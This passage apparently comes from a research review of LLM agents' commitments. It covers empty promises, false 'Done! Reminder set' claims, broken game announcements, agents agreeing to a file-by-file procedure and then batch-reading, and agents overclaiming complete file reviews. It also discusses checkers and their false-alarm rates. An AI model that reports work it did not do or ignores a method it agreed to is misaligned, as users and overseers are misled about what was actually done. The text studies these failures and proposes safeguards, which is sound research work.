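| The agent broke a promise it could have kept | The agent has a scheduler and does not use it | The record of what the agent did later |
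| The agent reported work it had not done | The agent writes "Done! Reminder set" without setting one | The record of its tool calls up to that point |

An agent that promises something it has no tool to do still creates a commitment, and it will violate that commitment when the deadline passes. But anyone who knows the agent's tools can detect the problem as soon as the agent makes the promise. Penalizing the agent won't help, because its operator has to supply the missing tool or stop the agent from making such promises. A false report violates a different kind of commitment, called a dialectical commitment, which is about the truth of a statement.

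### Promises the agent could never keep

*Empty Commitments* defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent hands back control. The promise can be empty for three reasons:

- **Capability:** the agent lacks the means, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
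- **Time:** the agent will not be running when it is supposed to act.
- **Other people:** the agent promises that a colleague will call back but has no way to ask one.

The study counts two other faults as failures. A promise is unanchored if the agent has the right tool but does not call it in the same turn. A false action claim reports something as done when no tool call did it.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise: 93 for reminders, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. They gave these requests to four small models (8 to 14 billion parameters) with publicly available weights, in five setups. The prompt did not describe what the agent could do after its turn.

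| Setup | Replies with a failure |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

When the model had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% a false action claim. In a further 41.2%, the model openly declined or told users how to do the task themselves.

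The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of requests. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found no usable requests, because people rarely asked chatbots to do something later. They wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates and took the rest from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. When the models had no tools, the template requests led to failures 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for voice commands and 12.0% for support messages. Small models clearly make promises they can't keep, but a shop's support agent would probably do so less often than the 45.9% suggests.

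With no tools and no stated limits, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of replies and declined openly in 81.6%. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all setups. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every reply in the study, including its own, and the human labels cover only the four small models, so nobody checked the 4.4% independently. The gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is too large to be due only to bias in the judging, but the 4.4% is uncertain.

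With a scheduler available, the four small models made no tool call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked for missing details. One of the four, Gemma, had no such promises, and the interval around GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 1.2% includes zero. The results therefore do not clearly show that promises without the necessary call remain in every model, as the researchers conclude.

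### Three fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is a short paragraph of facts in the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A stronger version, called a capability card, also tells the model to either call the tool now or not promise. The third fix runs the checker on every reply and has the same model rewrite any that the checker flags. The table gives the changes for the small models in percentage points. A wrongly refused request is one that the agent declined but could have carried out.

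| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts adds almost no overhead and helps a lot when the agent has no tools, but it doesn't make an agent use a scheduler it has. The card makes agents too cautious. Rewriting looks best, but the checker has to make an extra pass on every reply, and with a memory tool, rewriting raised wrong refusals by 5.0 points. It also never adds the missing tool call, so the user learns that there is no reminder but still doesn't get one. The study probably overstates how well rewriting works, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results.

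To test the checker, two people labelled 300 of the replies, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed almost perfectly on the outcome (kappa 0.94), while the checker agreed with them less closely (kappa 0.70). The checker caught 92% of the failures they identified, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. Its typical mistake was to treat an open refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. If every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the failure rate with no tools is still at least 31.5%.

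### Announcements that models do not follow

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they announce. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play six standard games. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone does better if they all order the cheap one. Averaged over models and games, the model's action differed from its announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

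The models did not make these announcements themselves, so "promise" is too strong a word for them. Each prompt listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and included a question about what the model would actually do. Under the rules, the model was to maximise its own payout and faced no penalty for deviating. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt, so nobody relied on the announcement. On Singh's account, a commitment exists once the debtor declares it under the right conventions, and this experiment had neither a declaration by the model nor a convention that made announcements binding.

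The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, which is a sensible control. They argue that if a model deviates from an assigned announcement, it would probably also deviate from its own, but the experiment does not test this.

The 56.6% deviation rate is lower than would be expected from a model that ignored its announcements completely. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the number of scenarios implies that each announcement comes up equally often. Such a model would therefore deviate half the time in the two-action games and five times out of six in the others, which averages 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. For the average model, the announcement seems to have made the announced action slightly more likely.

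The models' explanations suggest that they worked out the best move and paid little attention to what they had supposedly announced. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for 20,428 deviations. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking an announcement. The models were more willing to deviate when it did not harm the others, taking 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming them but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at their expense.

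The instruction to maximise payouts probably matters too, as a similar instruction did in Huang and colleagues' contract experiments.

### Newer models and their own announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let newer models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements varied widely between games.

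| Model | A game with a low rate | A game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Language models often fail to follow through on announcements that they wrote themselves, and a good record in one kind of dealing is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. A marketplace should be wary of trusting an agent with large orders just because it behaved well in small ones.

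Models sometimes broke fewer announcements as they gained experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to more than 30%. Some broken announcements did no harm. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off.

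In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. However, the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so neither an agent's visible reasoning nor its actions are enough on their own to show whether it means to keep its promises.

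In the result most relevant to commitment protocols, one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding and ordered the cheap dish when the others announced it, while the Claude agents treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive one. The gaps in earnings were much smaller in the other games. An agreed meaning for announcements would at least have given Llama a basis for deciding whether to rely on them, but the models were not told in either experiment that announcements were binding.

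### Agreeing to a method and then ignoring it

A promise can also be about how the agent will do its work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then reads all fifty files with a single batch call. In 60 sessions with six older models, no model followed the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions but never did.

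The 0% applies only to the plainest wording, "check these files", and an operator can do a lot to raise it. Claude Sonnet 4 complied 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned a deadline or explicitly forbade batch reading. GPT-4o reached 48% with the deadline but stayed at 0% with the ban. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, and a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions.

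Shin also argues that the gap is inevitable in models trained with rewards that depend only on their text. The proof shows that such rewards do not favour a model that follows the procedure over one that only claims to, but this doesn't mean that every model will cheat. In Shin's tests, models were instructed to record a reason for each decision and to mask personal data before analysing it. They recorded the reasons in 97% of sessions but masked the data in only 4%.

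The text of a session is poor evidence of what the agent did. Nine people read sessions without the tool-call logs, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Judging compliance from the text alone can therefore be unfair to an agent that kept its word.

An agent's choice to read files one at a time is internal, like the merchant's choice of cello string in Singh's example. A tool-call log shows some of these choices, but only to whoever holds the log, usually the agent's own principal. A user can therefore enforce "read each file individually" more easily than a trading partner can.

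### Reporting work that was not done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with their tool calls. They gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. A file counted as read if even one line that appeared in no other file reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

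| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| It did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count both of the first two groups as misleading, which gives their headline figure of about 80%. A commitment protocol needs to treat the two groups differently. An agent that falsely claims a complete review violates its commitment to the truth of that claim, but an agent that doesn't mention the gap violates a commitment only if the protocol requires it to disclose gaps. This distinction would change the assessment of some models, such as Grok-4.6, which made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%.

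The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to pass parts of the work to subagents, which are agents they direct, improved coverage but not honesty. Half of the reviews that remained incomplete still came with a false claim. A customer who takes "done" as proof that an agent discharged its commitment would therefore often be wrong.

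These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Task difficulty may help explain why GPT-6.1 Sol made no false action claims about reminders, since setting a reminder takes one tool call and reviewing a repository takes many. But the two studies tested different models, so comparing them can't show whether task difficulty caused the difference.

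### Deciding whether a chat message cancels a promise

A checker that reads chat also has to recognise when a promise no longer binds an agent. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* shows that agents themselves often get this wrong. It evaluates six models on the work-channel test described earlier, in which somebody cancels a promised action such as booking a room.

Smaller models tended to carry out promises that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled the promise, typically after acknowledging the message. Larger models instead dropped promises that were still in force. Without a policy on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs in which a colleague without authority told it not to bother. Adding a paragraph to the prompt limiting cancellation to the requester or a person they named largely fixed this for the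 larger models, but it did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises.

The researchers also let five of the models keep a written ledger of their promises, which nearly eliminated the forgetting in four of them. The ledger tracks a commitment's state, but the rule about who can change it has to come from elsewhere. Without the policy, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, the ledgers recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel. A monitor that relied on such a ledger would wrongly treat the agent as released by the creditor. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6-luna handled 83% of runs correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

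### Why most accusations can be wrong

Suppose a marketplace checks 1,000 promises, and agents broke 50 of them. Its checker catches 92% of the broken promises and wrongly flags 10% of the kept ones. The 92% comes from the checker in *Empty Commitments*, which looks for somewhat different faults, and the 10% is hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promises | 46 | 4 | 50 |
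| Kept promises | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 141 | 859 | 1,000 |

The checker makes 46 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its accusations are right. In general, if b is the share of promises that agents broke, d the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of kept promises that it wrongly flags, then:

share of accusations that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

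If agents had broken half of the promises, about 90% of the violations that the same checker reported would be real. With only 5% broken, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% to reach that figure. A test on examples with many failures is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will perform in a marketplace where most agents keep their promises.

*Empty Commitments* reports a study of 49,368 real chatbot replies sampled from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbots had no tools. To save money, the researchers ran their checker only on the 6,569 replies with promise-like wording and a random 1,994 of the rest. People reviewed 49 of the empty commitments it flagged and confirmed only 7 (14.3%), whereas its precision on the benchmark was 69%. Empty commitments were rare, at roughly 0.4 per 1,000 replies by the researchers' corrected estimate. The conversations also contained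 stories and draft emails, in which the promises were not the chatbot's own.

A marketplace that fined or suspended agents whenever its checker flagged them would mostly punish honest ones. Basing penalties on the number of flags would be especially unfair to busy merchants. A merchant that made 200 promises and kept them all could expect 20 false flags, so a rule that suspended merchants after three flags would almost certainly suspend it. Basing penalties on the share of promises flagged would be fairer, but it still wouldn't show which flags were correct.

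Requiring a second checker to agree might help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 42 correct accusations and 9 or 10 false ones would remain. But two language models that read the same ambiguous sentence will probably make many of the same mistakes, so it would be better to check different evidence next, such as the payment and shipping records. The flag would then only start an inquiry, and any sanction would depend on what the inquiry found.

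### Confirming promises in a fixed form

Agents can avoid much of this uncertainty by settling the meaning of a promise when they make it. If the merchant's agent writes "I'll get the figs out to you this week", the customer's agent can turn the sentence into a draft:

C(merchant, customer, pay for order 17 before day 10, ship order 17 before day 13)

The merchant's agent then accepts the draft, corrects it or refuses it. Only an accepted draft counts as a commitment, and an ordinary monitor can track it without interpreting prose. Fornara and Colombetti already treat requests this way.

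The acceptance also needs a fixed form, because "OK" may signal understanding, politeness or approval, as Jacucci (2026) notes in *Traceable Commitments in LLM-Mediated Organizational Work*. Jacucci proposes labelling important messages with the sender's role and the kind of act, and recording an explicit acceptance or refusal. The proposal is conceptual and still needs a prototype and pilot studies, but it would be easy to try in a sale, where only a few messages create obligations.

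Agents should probably confirm only promises that involve money, deadlines or work that others depend on, because confirming every pleasantry would be tiresome. A language model can still turn the conversation into a draft, and a mistake at this stage does little harm because the other side can correct it before anyone relies on it.

A confirmed promise may still be impossible to keep. For example, an agent that can't set reminders might accept a clear commitment to send one. For promises that depend on a tool, the acceptance could include the ID of the scheduled task or support ticket, and the platform that runs the tool could verify it. This would catch promises that are impossible or have no task or ticket behind them before the user relied on them. It would not stop a merchant from changing its mind later, so the commitment would still need a deadline and a record of what happened.

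A merchant might also benefit from sounding committed in the chat and then refusing to confirm. So the customer's agent should ask for confirmation before it pays, and treat a refusal as a sign that the merchant has promised nothing.
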